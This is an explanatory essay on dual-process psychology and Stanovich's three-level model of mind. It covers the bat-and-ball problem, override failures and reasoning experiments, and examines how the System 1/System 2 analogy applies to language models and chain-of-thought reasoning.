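# The tripartite model of mind and the System 1 / System 2 analogy for language models

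## What the analogy claims and the terms it uses

Dual-process theories in psychology divide human thinking into fast, intuitive processes and slow, deliberate ones. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the names System 1 and System 2 for these. AI researchers have applied the same names to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In their analogy, a model that answers a question immediately does something like intuition, and a model that writes out its reasoning first does something like deliberation. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, who introduced the labels System 1 and System 2, later split the deliberate side in two, which gave him a "tripartite" model of the mind with three levels.

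### The bat-and-ball problem

Psychologists and AI researchers illustrate the distinction with the same short problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

The ball costs 5 cents, although the answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents and the bat a dollar, the bat would cost only 90 cents more. Let x be the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs x + 1.00, and the two together cost x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10. Subtracting 1.00 from both sides gives 2x = 0.10, so x = 0.05 and the bat costs $1.05.

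Drossbucket's blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) traces the problem to a paper by Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who reported that almost everyone they asked felt an initial pull towards 10 cents. They attributed this to how naturally $1.10 splits into a dollar and ten cents. Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005) combined the problem with two similar ones to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. One asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes (the tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right answer is 5). The other asks when a patch of lily pads covered half a lake if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake in 48 days (the tempting answer is 24 days, but the right answer is 47). All three problems require only school arithmetic. Frederick meant the test to measure how well people resist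 the first response that comes to mind and reflect on the question.

Many people do not manage it. Frederick collected answers from 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates, and they solved an average of 1.24 of the three problems. A third solved none, and 17 percent solved all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where scores were highest, fewer than half of respondents solved all three.

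Frederick had several reasons to think that a tempting answer, rather than difficulty alone, caused the errors. People mostly gave the same wrong answers. Some had written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out in favour of 5, and nobody had done the reverse. People who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier than the solvers did. They guessed that 92 percent of people would get it right, while the solvers guessed 62 percent. And people did far better on a problem with the same structure but no convenient split, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel, so the bagel costs 12. The crossed-out answers are good evidence that some solvers thought of 10 cents first, but they cannot show that all of them did.

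### Type 1 and Type 2 processing

Stanovich and Jonathan Evans, another leading dual-process theorist, defined their terms in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013), a reply to critics of such theories. In their account, the defining feature of Type 1 processing is autonomy, meaning that once something triggers it, it runs without further control. It also makes little or no demand on working memory, the limited store in which a person briefly holds and manipulates information. Recognising a face is Type 1 processing, and so is having "10 cents" come to mind on reading the problem.

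Type 2 processing needs working memory. To check the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem, a person has to suppose that the ball costs 10 cents, work out what the bat would then cost, and compare the result with the conditions given in the problem. They also have to keep this supposition separate from what they believe about the price. Stanovich calls this separation cognitive decoupling, and he and Evans treat cognitive decoupling and the load on working memory as the defining features of Type 2 processing.

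Popular accounts usually lead with other contrasts: fast versus slow, unconscious versus conscious, associative versus rule-based, and biased versus correct. Evans and Stanovich regard all of these as correlates that often accompany the two types but do not define them. For example, a person can reason through working memory quickly and carelessly, and a rule that someone has practised for years can run automatically. They are most insistent that bias and correctness do not define the types, since Type 1 processing often gives the right answer and Type 2 processing can go wrong.

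Some theorists hold that the two types of processing run side by side and compete. Evans and Stanovich, like Kahneman, favour a default-interventionist account, in which Type 1 processing supplies a default answer and Type 2 processing may step in. Getting from 10 cents to 5 cents then takes an override that suppresses the default and reasoning that produces a better answer. Whether the override happens depends partly on how right the first answer feels. People who are confident of an intuition spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

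Stanovich chose System 1 and System 2 in 1999 as neutral labels for a dozen or so existing theories. He and Jonathan Evans later replaced "System" with "Type", partly because "System" suggested that exactly two brain systems carry out the processing. There are many autonomous processes, and they have little in common beyond their autonomy: some are innate, some are emotional, and some are skills learned by long practice. Other authors had also attached the labels to a bolder theory, that humans have an evolutionarily old mind and a new one. "Type" refers to a kind of processing and leaves open how many systems carry it out. Stanovich and Evans now discourage the older terms, but AI researchers have mostly kept them.

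### The same problem in a language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts the tokens so far into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. Software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 200 tokens therefore takes about 200 forward passes.

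Suppose first that the model must answer the bat-and-ball problem with only a price. It then has to do any work between the question and the first token of the price in a single pass through its layers. In *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021) gave the problem to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and it answered 10 cents. They then changed only the total.

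| Total price | GPT-3's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| $1.20 | 20 cents | 10 cents |
| $1.30 | 30 cents | 15 cents |
| $1.70 | 70 cents | 35 cents |

Four prompts are very few, but they suggest that GPT-3 was not merely repeating a famous wrong answer from its training text, because its answer changed with the total. The answers were exactly what subtracting a dollar from each total would give, which is the same shortcut that people take.

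*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied answers without written steps more directly, and in a much newer model than GPT-3. Instead of asking for a reply, it compared the probabilities that the model gave to the tempting price and to the correct one, across 200 variants of the problem. It tested two sizes of OLMo3, an openly published model, at many points during their initial training on text. The smaller one, with 7 billion adjustable parameters, gave a higher probability to the tempting price through most of its training. The larger, with 32 billion, came to give a higher probability to the correct price after enough training, but could still switch back and forth between one saved version and another.

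A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, and this text is called a chain of thought. In the bat-and-ball problem, it might call the ball's price x and the bat's x + 1.00, write the equation for the total, reduce it to 2x = 0.10, and only then give the price. Each token still comes from an ordinary forward pass through the same layers, but later passes take the earlier steps as input. Once "2x = 0.10" is in the text, the next pass only has to halve ten cents. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, compare the growing text to an external short-term memory, and the model's use of it to the way people do sums on a notepad.

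At first, users elicited chains of thought by prompting a model to reason step by step. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long chain of thought before it answers. This training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for outputs that score well, such as a correct final answer to a mathematics problem. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples of reasoning models. Many current models can answer either directly or after reasoning, and *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can set the amount of reasoning anywhere from none to high.

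### Four claims in one analogy

Writers who use the analogy differ on what counts as System 1 and System 2. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From System 1 to System 2*, a survey of reasoning models, say that ordinary models work like System 1 and reasoning models emulate System 2. Halimeh and colleagues apply the terms to two settings of the same model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style overview, classifies direct answers as System 1, and step-by-step methods and outside tools for looking up or processing information as System 2. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for engineers, classifies every model that generates text token by token as System 2, and reserves System 1 for programs that return a decision, such as whether an email is spam, after one or a few forward passes.

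The most precise version of the analogy likens System 1 to a single forward pass and System 2 to a chain of thought. It makes four claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

The analogy claims that the two modes differ in kind. Evans and Stanovich make this claim about people, and some of their critics reply that thinking only varies along a continuum from less effort to more. Evans and Stanovich accept that there is a continuum, but they place it within Type 2 processing, which can be more or less careful. The claim is harder to state for language models, because a chain of thought consists of forward passes. A difference in kind would have to come from the way the passes build on one another through the written text. A reasoning setting that runs by degrees from none to high also seems, on its face, to fit a continuum better than a difference in kind.

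The analogy also likens a forward pass to Type 1 processing. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that the pass is automatic and runs in one direction, and that the model has no short-term memory in which to revisit its assumptions or try an alternative. These features correspond fairly closely to autonomy and independence from working memory. The comparison therefore holds only if nothing inside the layers does the job that working memory does in people. It also requires judging a process by how it runs, not by whether the answer is right. Wen and colleagues judge by the answer when they label the correct price "System 2 thinking", although their models wrote no steps. Hagendorff and colleagues, by contrast, allow that a model can solve such problems through well-developed intuition.

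On the same view, a chain of thought resembles Type 2 processing because it is serial, takes time, and holds intermediate results for later steps to use. Writers mean different things by this resemblance. Li and colleagues describe reasoning models as closely mimicking human deliberation. Halimeh and colleagues make the much weaker claim that the parallel is "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning that it concerns inputs and outputs, not the underlying computation. Hagendorff and colleagues also caution that they are not equating the processes in models with those in people. Evidence about a model's internal workings could refute the stronger claim without affecting the weaker one.

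The last claim is practical, and it is why engineers took an interest. If the analogy holds, models that answer at once should make the errors that people make when they go with their first thought, and whatever counts as deliberation should correct those errors. Nye and colleagues used GPT-3 to propose the next sentence of a story and a separate program to keep track of where each character was and what they held. The program rejected any sentence that contradicted this record, such as one in which Mary drops an apple that Daniel is holding. Prompting a model to write out steps is a simpler remedy, and training it to do so by reinforcement learning is a more thorough one.

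No single answer can settle whether this prediction is right. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) describes a method that explores several lines of reasoning and uses a small predictor to decide which to pursue. Its analysis of failures includes a chain of reasoning that subtracts $1.00 from $1.10, concludes that the ball costs 10 cents, and may score well because it reads smoothly. This error occurs in written steps, but people also make mistakes in Type 2 processing, so it does not refute the analogy. A correct price given immediately would not refute it either. A better test is whether the conditions that change people's answers, such as pressure to respond quickly or an instruction to reason carefully, have counterparts that change a model's answers in the same way.

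Stanovich's three-level model splits Type 2 processing between an algorithmic mind and a reflective mind. The algorithmic mind suppresses responses and reasons about hypothetical situations, while the goals and habits of thought in the reflective mind determine when that work begins. Even if a chain of thought resembles the work of the algorithmic mind, something else would have to play the part of the reflective mind. That could be something in the model, or the people and software that control how much the model writes.

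## Stanovich's three-level model of the mind

Stanovich's three-level model separates the capacity to reason from the goals and habits that determine whether a person uses it. The model is meant to explain why two people who know the same algebra and have the same capacity for reasoning can give different answers to the bat-and-ball problem, one answering 5 cents and the other 10, because only one of them stopped to check. Stanovich asked whether it was time for a "tri-process theory" in a book chapter, *Distinguishing the reflective, algorithmic, and autonomous minds* (2009), and worked one out in *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* (2011).

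### Three levels of control

Type 1 processing comes from the autonomous mind. Stanovich calls its contents "the autonomous set of systems", in the plural, because Type 1 processes share little beyond their autonomy. Intuition is therefore not a single faculty that works well or badly as a whole. In a newsletter interview, Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich says that the vast majority of autonomous responses are perfectly rational; his model concerns the situations in which they are not.

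In Stanovich's model, the algorithmic mind suppresses responses and carries out hypothetical reasoning. He links it to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning instead of recalling what one has learned. People differ widely in fluid intelligence, but he expects few such differences of degree in the autonomous mind.

The reflective mind holds a person's goals and thinking dispositions. Evans and Stanovich's examples of these dispositions include collecting information before making up one's mind, looking for other points of view, and matching the strength of an opinion to the strength of the evidence. Measures of thinking dispositions record what someone tends to do, unlike measures of cognitive ability, which record how well they can do it.

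Stanovich took the word "minds" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009), Stanovich explains that Dennett titled a 1996 book *Kinds of Minds* to suggest that the human brain contains control systems of very different types. Some aspects of the human mind resemble the minds of other animals and some do not. Evans and Stanovich use the three "minds" to describe a hierarchy of control, though the name can misleadingly suggest three organs that each think separately. An autonomous process runs to its end unless inhibition at the algorithmic level stops it, and that inhibition begins only when goals and dispositions at the reflective level trigger it. Evans and Stanovich note that AI researchers often build such high-level goals into their agents.

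The levels also work together on a single piece of thinking. Suppose a smoker wonders whether to go on wanting cigarettes. The question concerns a goal, so it belongs to the reflective level, but to consider it the smoker has to imagine having different desires, which draws on the algorithmic mind. Stanovich regards this ability to evaluate one's own goals as essential to personal autonomy, because without it people would pursue whatever goals their genes and upbringing had given them.

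### Decoupling and its cost

Both suppressing a response and reasoning about a hypothetical situation depend on cognitive decoupling. Stanovich's account of it draws on the psychologist Alan Leslie's theory of pretend play. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone has to think of the banana as a telephone without coming to believe that bananas are telephones. Leslie proposed that the child copies the ordinary, "primary" representation of the banana and cuts the copy's links to the world. The child can then change this "secondary" representation without changing what they know about bananas.

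Adults do the same when they deliberate. A driver considering another route home has to imagine turning left without doing it, and must not remember the imagined traffic jam as a real one. Stanovich argues that hypothetical thinking requires this separation, because a person who came to believe a supposition would no longer be treating it as hypothetical.

Decoupling takes effort because the person has to maintain the separation for as long as the reasoning lasts. The actual situation keeps drawing their attention, and resisting it can feel unpleasant. Stanovich gives an evolutionary reason for this in the Beautiful Minds interview. Our ancestors were the first creatures to rely heavily on mental simulation, and it would have been dangerous for them to become "unhooked" from the world too much of the time.

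The evolutionary story is speculative, but there is better evidence that Type 2 processing draws on a limited capacity. Evans and Stanovich point out that working memory capacity predicts performance on a wide range of tasks and correlates highly with fluid intelligence. Stanovich conjectures that fluid intelligence tests mainly measure the ability to keep representations decoupled while a simulation runs. The correlation fits this conjecture but does not establish it, because working memory and fluid intelligence could both depend on something else, such as the ability to sustain attention.

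### An override from start to finish

In the bat-and-ball problem, the autonomous mind supplies the response "10 cents" before any override begins. The numbers in the problem prime this answer, and the person will give it unless something intervenes.

The person then has to notice that the answer needs checking. In *Rationality and the reflective mind*, Stanovich treats detecting the need to interrupt autonomous processing as the key function of the reflective level. People are more likely to detect this need if they habitually check their first answers, and less likely if they have a strong feeling that the answer is right.

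Once the reflective level initiates an override, the algorithmic level has to inhibit the tempting answer, "10 cents". This inhibition has to continue while the person looks for another answer, because "10 cents" remains available.

Inhibition alone leaves them with no answer. To find a replacement, they suppose the ball has some unknown price and work out which price fits the problem's conditions. This step requires knowledge as well as capacity. Stanovich calls the rules, procedures and strategies a person has stored "mindware", a term he took from the cognitive scientist David Perkins. Here the mindware is school algebra, which gives the answer, 5 cents.

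In this sequence, the reflective mind starts an override and the algorithmic mind sustains it. In *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, a review of Stanovich's book, Woods (2012) sees a problem with this division. If starting an override is deliberate Type 2 processing, something must have started that processing too, and so on without end. If an override starts automatically, the regress stops, but the reflective mind then seems to depend on something very like Type 1 processing, and the most reflective people would be those whose reflection starts automatically.

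Woods suggests distinguishing between a process that starts automatically and one that also finishes automatically. *Why It Matters* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich's paper, similarly argues that Type 2 processes may also start automatically but need working memory to finish. This removes the regress and preserves the definition of Type 2 processing. It also makes the reflective mind less like a supervisor who weighs each case and more like a set of innate and learned triggers that differ from person to person.

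### Where the solution can break down

The person may never call for an override. They write down 10 cents and move on without using their algebra or their capacity for reasoning. Woods reports that Stanovich's book classifies the bat-and-ball error this way. Frederick found that people who answered 10 cents thought the problem was easier than the solvers did, which is consistent with this classification because someone who finds a problem easy has little reason to check the answer. A warning that the obvious answer is wrong should help such a person, but a lesson in algebra should not.

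A person may also start an override but fail to sustain it. For example, they sense that 10 cents is wrong and begin to work out an alternative, but lose track of the quantities and fall back on their first answer. Stanovich (2020), in *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, the Russian translation of a 2016 chapter, reserves the term "override failure" for cases like this, in which Type 2 processing occurs but does not replace the intuitive answer. Earlier writers often used the term for any error in which an intuitive answer prevailed.

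Stanovich illustrates this with the Linda problem, devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and social justice as a student, and people judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The second description cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould knew this, but wrote that a voice in his head kept insisting that Linda could not be just a bank teller. Someone who felt this conflict and still chose the second description would have failed to sustain an override. Stanovich thinks that most people who get the problem wrong feel little or no conflict, and so never start an override.

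Missing mindware produces a different kind of failure. Suppose someone tests the tempting answer by adding a 10-cent ball to a $1.10 bat. The total is $1.20, so they know 10 cents is wrong, but without algebra they may not know how to find the right price. They could still find it by trying smaller prices, and Woods observes that all but young children have the necessary arithmetic. Missing knowledge is therefore a poor explanation of most bat-and-ball errors. It matters more where the relevant rules are less familiar. Stanovich cites studies in which people with severe gambling problems lacked knowledge of probability.

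Finally, a person can reason deliberately and still reason badly. Stanovich calls one form of this serial associative cognition with a focal bias. "Serial associative" means that each thought leads to the next by association, and "focal bias" means that the person builds everything on the first model of the situation that comes to mind. In the bat-and-ball problem, someone might assume that the bat costs a dollar, subtract a dollar from the total, and confirm that the two prices add up to $1.10. Because they never consider another price for the bat, they don't notice that the prices differ by 90 cents instead of the required dollar.

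Serial associative cognition is Type 2 processing, but it takes less effort than a full simulation, which requires the person to construct alternatives and keep them apart. Stanovich attributes its appeal to people's tendency to act as "cognitive misers", who use whichever method takes the least effort. Usually that means accepting an autonomous response. When people do deliberate, the same tendency leads them to prefer shallow deliberation to a thorough search. Telling people to think harder may therefore have little effect unless they also have a reason to consider another model, since they may put the extra effort into the one they already have.

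According to the psychologist Gordon Pennycook, a person who notices a conflict may use Type 2 processing to rationalise the first answer instead of decoupling from it. Evidence that someone took a long time or thought hard therefore does not show that they attempted an override.

These failures are easier to separate in theory than in an experiment. In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich argues that a person's chance of noticing a conflict depends on how well they have learned the rule that conflicts with their intuition. He describes a continuum from no knowledge of the rule to complete mastery. The table applies this continuum to the method for solving the bat-and-ball problem.

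| How well the person has learned the method | What happens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or too poorly to retrieve it | No conflict arises | 10 cents |
| Well enough to use it if prompted | The person fails to notice the conflict | 10 cents |
| Well enough to notice the conflict | The person attempts an override and fails | 10 cents |
| Well enough to compute the answer reliably | The override succeeds | 5 cents |
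| So well that it has become automatic | The correct answer prevails without an override | 5 cents |

The bottom row is an exception to the simple picture in which intuition produces the error and deliberation corrects it, because someone who has practised the method enough can reach 5 cents through Type 1 processing alone. *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* criticises Evans and Stanovich's explanation of reasoning errors for relying on the exclusivity assumption, that only deliberation can produce some answers. Stanovich's continuum drops that assumption for well-practised rules. A correct answer then no longer shows that the person overrode an intuitive response, so researchers need other evidence of how they reached it.

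### Why intelligent people can judge badly

People taking an intelligence test know that they have to concentrate. The instructions make clear what each question asks, and the questions usually have no tempting wrong answer like the one in the bat-and-ball problem. In Stanovich's terms, people know from the test itself that Type 2 processing is necessary, so the test measures only how well their algorithmic mind carries it out.

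Woods gives an example of how a test can also make decoupling easier. "All living things need water; roses need water; so, roses are living things" is an invalid argument with a true conclusion. To reject it, a person has to set aside what they know about roses. A test of critical thinking would use this version, but an intelligence test would replace the terms with As, Bs and Cs, leaving no knowledge to set aside.

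Outside a test, nobody warns people that an intuition is about to mislead them. Someone choosing a loan or judging a news story has to notice this for themselves, and intelligence tests do not measure whether they would.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the consequence. Let *d* be the probability that a person detects the need for an override without prompting, and *s* the probability that they then complete it successfully. When the right answer requires an override, the probability of reaching it is *d* × *s*. Suppose that Anna has a powerful algorithmic mind but rarely questions her first thought, so her *s* is 0.9 and her *d* is 0.3. Ben is less able but more careful, with an *s* of 0.6 and a *d* of 0.8. Without prompting, as in everyday life, Anna is right 27 percent of the time and Ben 48 percent. When clear instructions raise *d* to 1 for both of them, as on an intelligence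 test, Anna is right 90 percent of the time and Ben 60 percent.

Stanovich therefore treats intelligence as only one contributor to rationality. He and Evans apply "rational" to the whole person, not to any one process. A face-recognition system can be efficient or inefficient, but it makes no sense to call it irrational. The same is true of the algorithmic mind, which can work well toward a poor goal or go unused when the person needs it.

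Intelligent people can also acquire bad mindware. *A Taxonomy of Bias*, a forum post that summarises this part of Stanovich's work, cites a survey of a Canadian club of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. Of the members surveyed, 44 percent believed in astrology and 56 percent in extraterrestrial visitors. Stanovich calls such beliefs "contaminated mindware", meaning mindware that leads to harmful actions and resists critical evaluation. A survey of one club is weak evidence about intelligent people in general, but it does show that a high IQ does not rule out such beliefs. This explanation is separate from the account of overrides, because a believer in astrology may deliberate carefully and often but use the wrong rules.

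Woods objects that Stanovich seems to assign a function to the algorithmic mind whenever intelligence tests measure it. If so, the claim that these tests do not measure the reflective mind is partly true by definition. The factual question is whether people of equal intelligence differ in what the tests leave out, and whether those differences affect how well they judge.

The same issue arises with tests of "executive function", which psychologists use to study how people control their own thinking. Stanovich argues that these tests measure the algorithmic mind, despite their name, because the examiner tells people what to do and so starts the override for them. Woods replies that people may have to keep choosing to sustain their effort long after the examiner's instruction. If he is right, no test isolates capacity completely, and *s* in the example above would depend partly on Anna's and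 Ben's dispositions.

### What the model predicts

The model most directly predicts that more intelligent people will do better on problems like the bat-and-ball problem, though not reliably, because they are better able to complete an override but may not start one. Evans and Stanovich report that, on many such tasks, intelligence correlates positively with giving the correct answer and negatively with giving the most common one. This pattern would be surprising if the most common answer reflected the sensible reading of the question, as some critics have argued.

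More intelligent people should lose their advantage when Type 1 processing already gives the right answer. Researchers have examined this with the Wason selection task, a card puzzle. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "If there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other." The right choice is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. About 10 percent of people choose correctly, and many choose A and 3, the cards named in the rule. When certain realistic subjects replace the letters and numbers, familiar cues point to the right cards. Stanovich and his colleague Richard West found that the correlation between performance and cognitive ability largely disappears in these versions.

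Instructions should matter most to people with the capacity to follow them. In the example above, raising *d* to 1 added 63 percentage points to Anna's chance of a right answer but only 12 to Ben's. Evans and colleagues tested something similar in 2010 by giving people arguments in which logic conflicted with belief, as in the argument about roses. People of higher ability resisted the influence of their beliefs only when the researchers told them to reason logically and draw necessary conclusions. This result strongly supports separating capacity from its use, because the same people had the capacity under both sets of instructions. It does not show what the reflective mind consists of, because the researchers themselves called for the override.

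The case for a third level also depends on thinking dispositions predicting good judgement among people of equal intelligence. If they did not, the algorithmic mind would explain everything the reflective mind is supposed to explain, and two levels would be enough. Woods notes that Stanovich claims "substantial and growing" evidence for this prediction, while conceding that the data on dispositions largely parallel the data on intelligence.

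## Experiments that separate intuitive from deliberate answers in people

Someone who answers 5 cents to the bat-and-ball problem may have overridden "10 cents" or may never have thought of it. Psychologists have tried to tell these cases apart by limiting deliberation or asking for an answer before deliberation can begin. Most experiments use problems in which a tempting answer conflicts with a rule of logic or probability. Early researchers expected intuition to produce the tempting answer and deliberation to produce the correct one. That expectation depends on the exclusivity assumption, which later experiments have cast doubt on.

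### Belief and logic in syllogisms

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true, however implausible they are. Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016) note in *When fast logic meets slow belief* that psychologists have studied how belief affects such reasoning for almost nine decades.

In the best-known experiment, from 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard varied the validity and believability of conclusions separately. The table gives an example of each combination and the percentage of such conclusions that people accepted.

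| Premises | Conclusion | Valid? | Believable? | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | Yes | No | 56% |
| No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No | Yes | 71% |
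| No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | No | No | 10% |

People accepted an average of 72.5 percent of valid conclusions and 40.5 percent of invalid ones. Whether a conclusion was believable had a larger effect than whether it was valid, since people accepted 80 percent of believable conclusions and 33 percent of unbelievable ones. Believability raised acceptance more for invalid arguments (61 percentage points) than for valid ones (33 points).

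Acceptance rates alone cannot establish that two processes are involved in belief bias, the tendency to accept believable conclusions more readily than unbelievable ones. A default-interventionist theorist would say that a believable conclusion feels right, so people accept it without checking the logic. In a commentary on Wim De Neys's *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, Hayes, Stephens and Dunn explain the bias with a single process. On their account, a person accumulates evidence until there is enough to answer "valid" or "invalid". A believable conclusion starts closer to "valid", so it needs less evidence for that answer.

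Response times help a little in separating intuitive from deliberate answers. *The intersection between Descriptivism and Meliorism in reasoning research* describes a study in which people who took longer over invalid arguments with believable conclusions also gave more logically correct answers. They may have spent the time looking for counterexamples. But people who take longer may also be more able or more motivated, so the correlation does not show that the extra time produced the correct answers.

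### Restricting time and memory

Experimenters can also limit deliberation directly. Type 2 processing needs working memory and usually takes time, so a deadline or a second task that occupies working memory should reduce Type 2 answers but not Type 1 answers.

In 2005, Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes found that time pressure made people rely more on whether a syllogism's conclusion was believable. In 2006, De Neys had people remember something else while they reasoned, and they gave fewer correct answers. Evans and Stanovich later cited such effects as evidence that correct answers to these problems require Type 2 processing.

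A deadline also gives people less time to read the question, so some of the extra errors may come from misreading it. A memory load avoids this problem if people can read at their own pace.

Later studies found smaller effects than the early ones. In one of the largest, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) tested a wide range of classic problems. De Neys reports that restricting deliberation lowered accuracy from about 62 percent to 52 percent. The number of correct answers thus fell by only about a sixth, whereas most should have disappeared if the problems required deliberation and the restrictions had prevented it. Some of the remaining correct answers could have been guesses, especially on problems with only two possible answers.

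Results are similarly weak outside logic. Some theorists hold that people cooperate by intuition and become selfish when they deliberate, while others hold the reverse. A 2019 meta-analysis by David Rand found that limiting deliberation or encouraging intuition increased cooperative choices by only 3.1 percent on average. De Neys also lists studies and large replications that found no effect. *The Dual Process model* reports an experiment on whether people judge that someone brought about a side effect intentionally. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. The experimenters expected a memory load to widen this gap, but the results only partly supported this prediction.

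Because these experiments compare averages, they do not show how any one person's answer would have changed. A fall from 62 to 52 percent could mean that a few people depended entirely on deliberation, or that everyone became slightly less reliable. A null result is also ambiguous, since people may have deliberated before the deadline or despite the load.

### Asking for two answers

In 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced the two-response paradigm, which records each person's first answer and then their final one. *Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers, used it with base-rate problems. In one such problem, a group might contain 995 accountants and 5 street artists. The experimenter describes one member, picked at random, as creative and untidy, and asks which job that person has. The description suggests an artist, but accountants outnumber artists by 199 to 1, so it would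 have to fit artists 199 times as often as accountants to make the two jobs equally likely.

In each trial, participants briefly saw four dots in a three-by-three grid and had to remember the pattern. The problem then appeared, and they had 3 seconds to answer it. The researchers chose this limit because, in earlier tests, people needed about that long to read the problem, move the mouse and click. Participants next picked the pattern they had seen out of four options, then answered the same problem again with no deadline and no dots to remember. Another study, *Reasoning about climate change*, asked participants to give "the very first answer that comes to mind", and later to take all the time they wanted.

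Every trial then falls into one of four patterns. The numbers in this table are invented.

| First answer | Final answer | Trials out of 100 | Simplest interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 70 | Deliberation did not correct the error |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | Deliberation corrected the error |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | Deliberation introduced an error |
| Right | Right | 15 | The person already had the right answer |

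In this example, 27 of the final answers are right, and 15 of those (56 percent) were right from the start. Only the other 12 fit the standard account, in which a person has a wrong intuition and then overrides it. Deliberation still raises the number of right answers from 18 to 27, but it corrects only 12 of the 82 wrong first answers, or about 15 percent.

The last row contains more than the few lucky guesses we would expect if the right answer required deliberation. In work published in 2017 and 2019, Bence Bago and De Neys found that people who ended with the right answer had often given it at the first stage. Many other studies have since found the same, and in his review De Neys concludes that corrections occur but are the exception. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* likewise reports that the "vast majority" of correct final answers needed no correction.

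People might still deliberate a little under a deadline and a load. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks* addressed this by running the design twice, with tighter restrictions the second time. The deadline fell from 6 seconds to 5.5, and the pattern used as the load grew from four crosses in a three-by-three grid to five in a four-by-four grid, which raised the number of possible patterns from 126 to 4,368. De Neys reports that such tightening usually doesn't change the results of reasoning studies.

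He also concedes that a defender of exclusivity can always reply that the restrictions were too weak, because dual-process theory does not specify how many seconds, or how much load, separate intuition from deliberation. The design may also understate what deliberation can do, because people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

### Looking for conflict behind a wrong answer

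The two-response design shows that some people get the right answer quickly. Researchers test whether people who get it wrong have any sense of the right answer by comparing their responses to two versions of a problem.

De Neys gives an example of a conflict problem in which people choose one of two trays of marbles and win a prize if they draw a red marble from it. The small tray holds 10 marbles, 1 of them red, and the large tray holds 100, 9 of them red. The small tray offers the better chance, 10 percent against 9, but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles. In the no-conflict version, the large tray has 11 red marbles, so it has both more red marbles and the better chance.

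Someone who only counts red marbles will choose the large tray in both versions, and should be equally quick and confident in both, because the count favours the large tray each time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant chooses the large tray both times, but takes 6 seconds with 95 percent confidence on the no-conflict version and 8 seconds with 80 percent confidence on the conflict version. The difference suggests that the proportions affected them even though they answered the conflict version wrongly.

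Most studies of this kind have found that people are slower and less confident when they give the tempting answer to a conflict problem, and the effect persists under deadlines and memory loads. This is some evidence against Stanovich's view that most people who get the Linda problem wrong feel little or no conflict. But De Neys also cites studies that failed to find the effect, and an average can hide large differences between people. *Slower is not always better* notes that people who slow down more on conflict problems are often more inclined to think analytically.

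Other explanations remain possible. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* describes the concern that conflict and no-conflict problems also differ in content or format, which could itself affect how long people take to answer. Some critics argue that people answer wrongly because they misunderstand the problem, in which case they had no intuition to override.

*Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* raises two further concerns. Conflict-detection experiments ask people for considered answers, so the signs of conflict may come from deliberation. Also, much of the evidence from base-rate problems involves extreme ratios such as 995 to 5, while studies of moderate ratios, such as 700 to 300, have given inconsistent results. Moderate problems are also harder to interpret. With 700 accountants and 300 artists, the two are equally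 likely if the description fits artists just 2.3 or so times as often as accountants. "Artist" may then be a sensible answer, in which case people have no error to detect.

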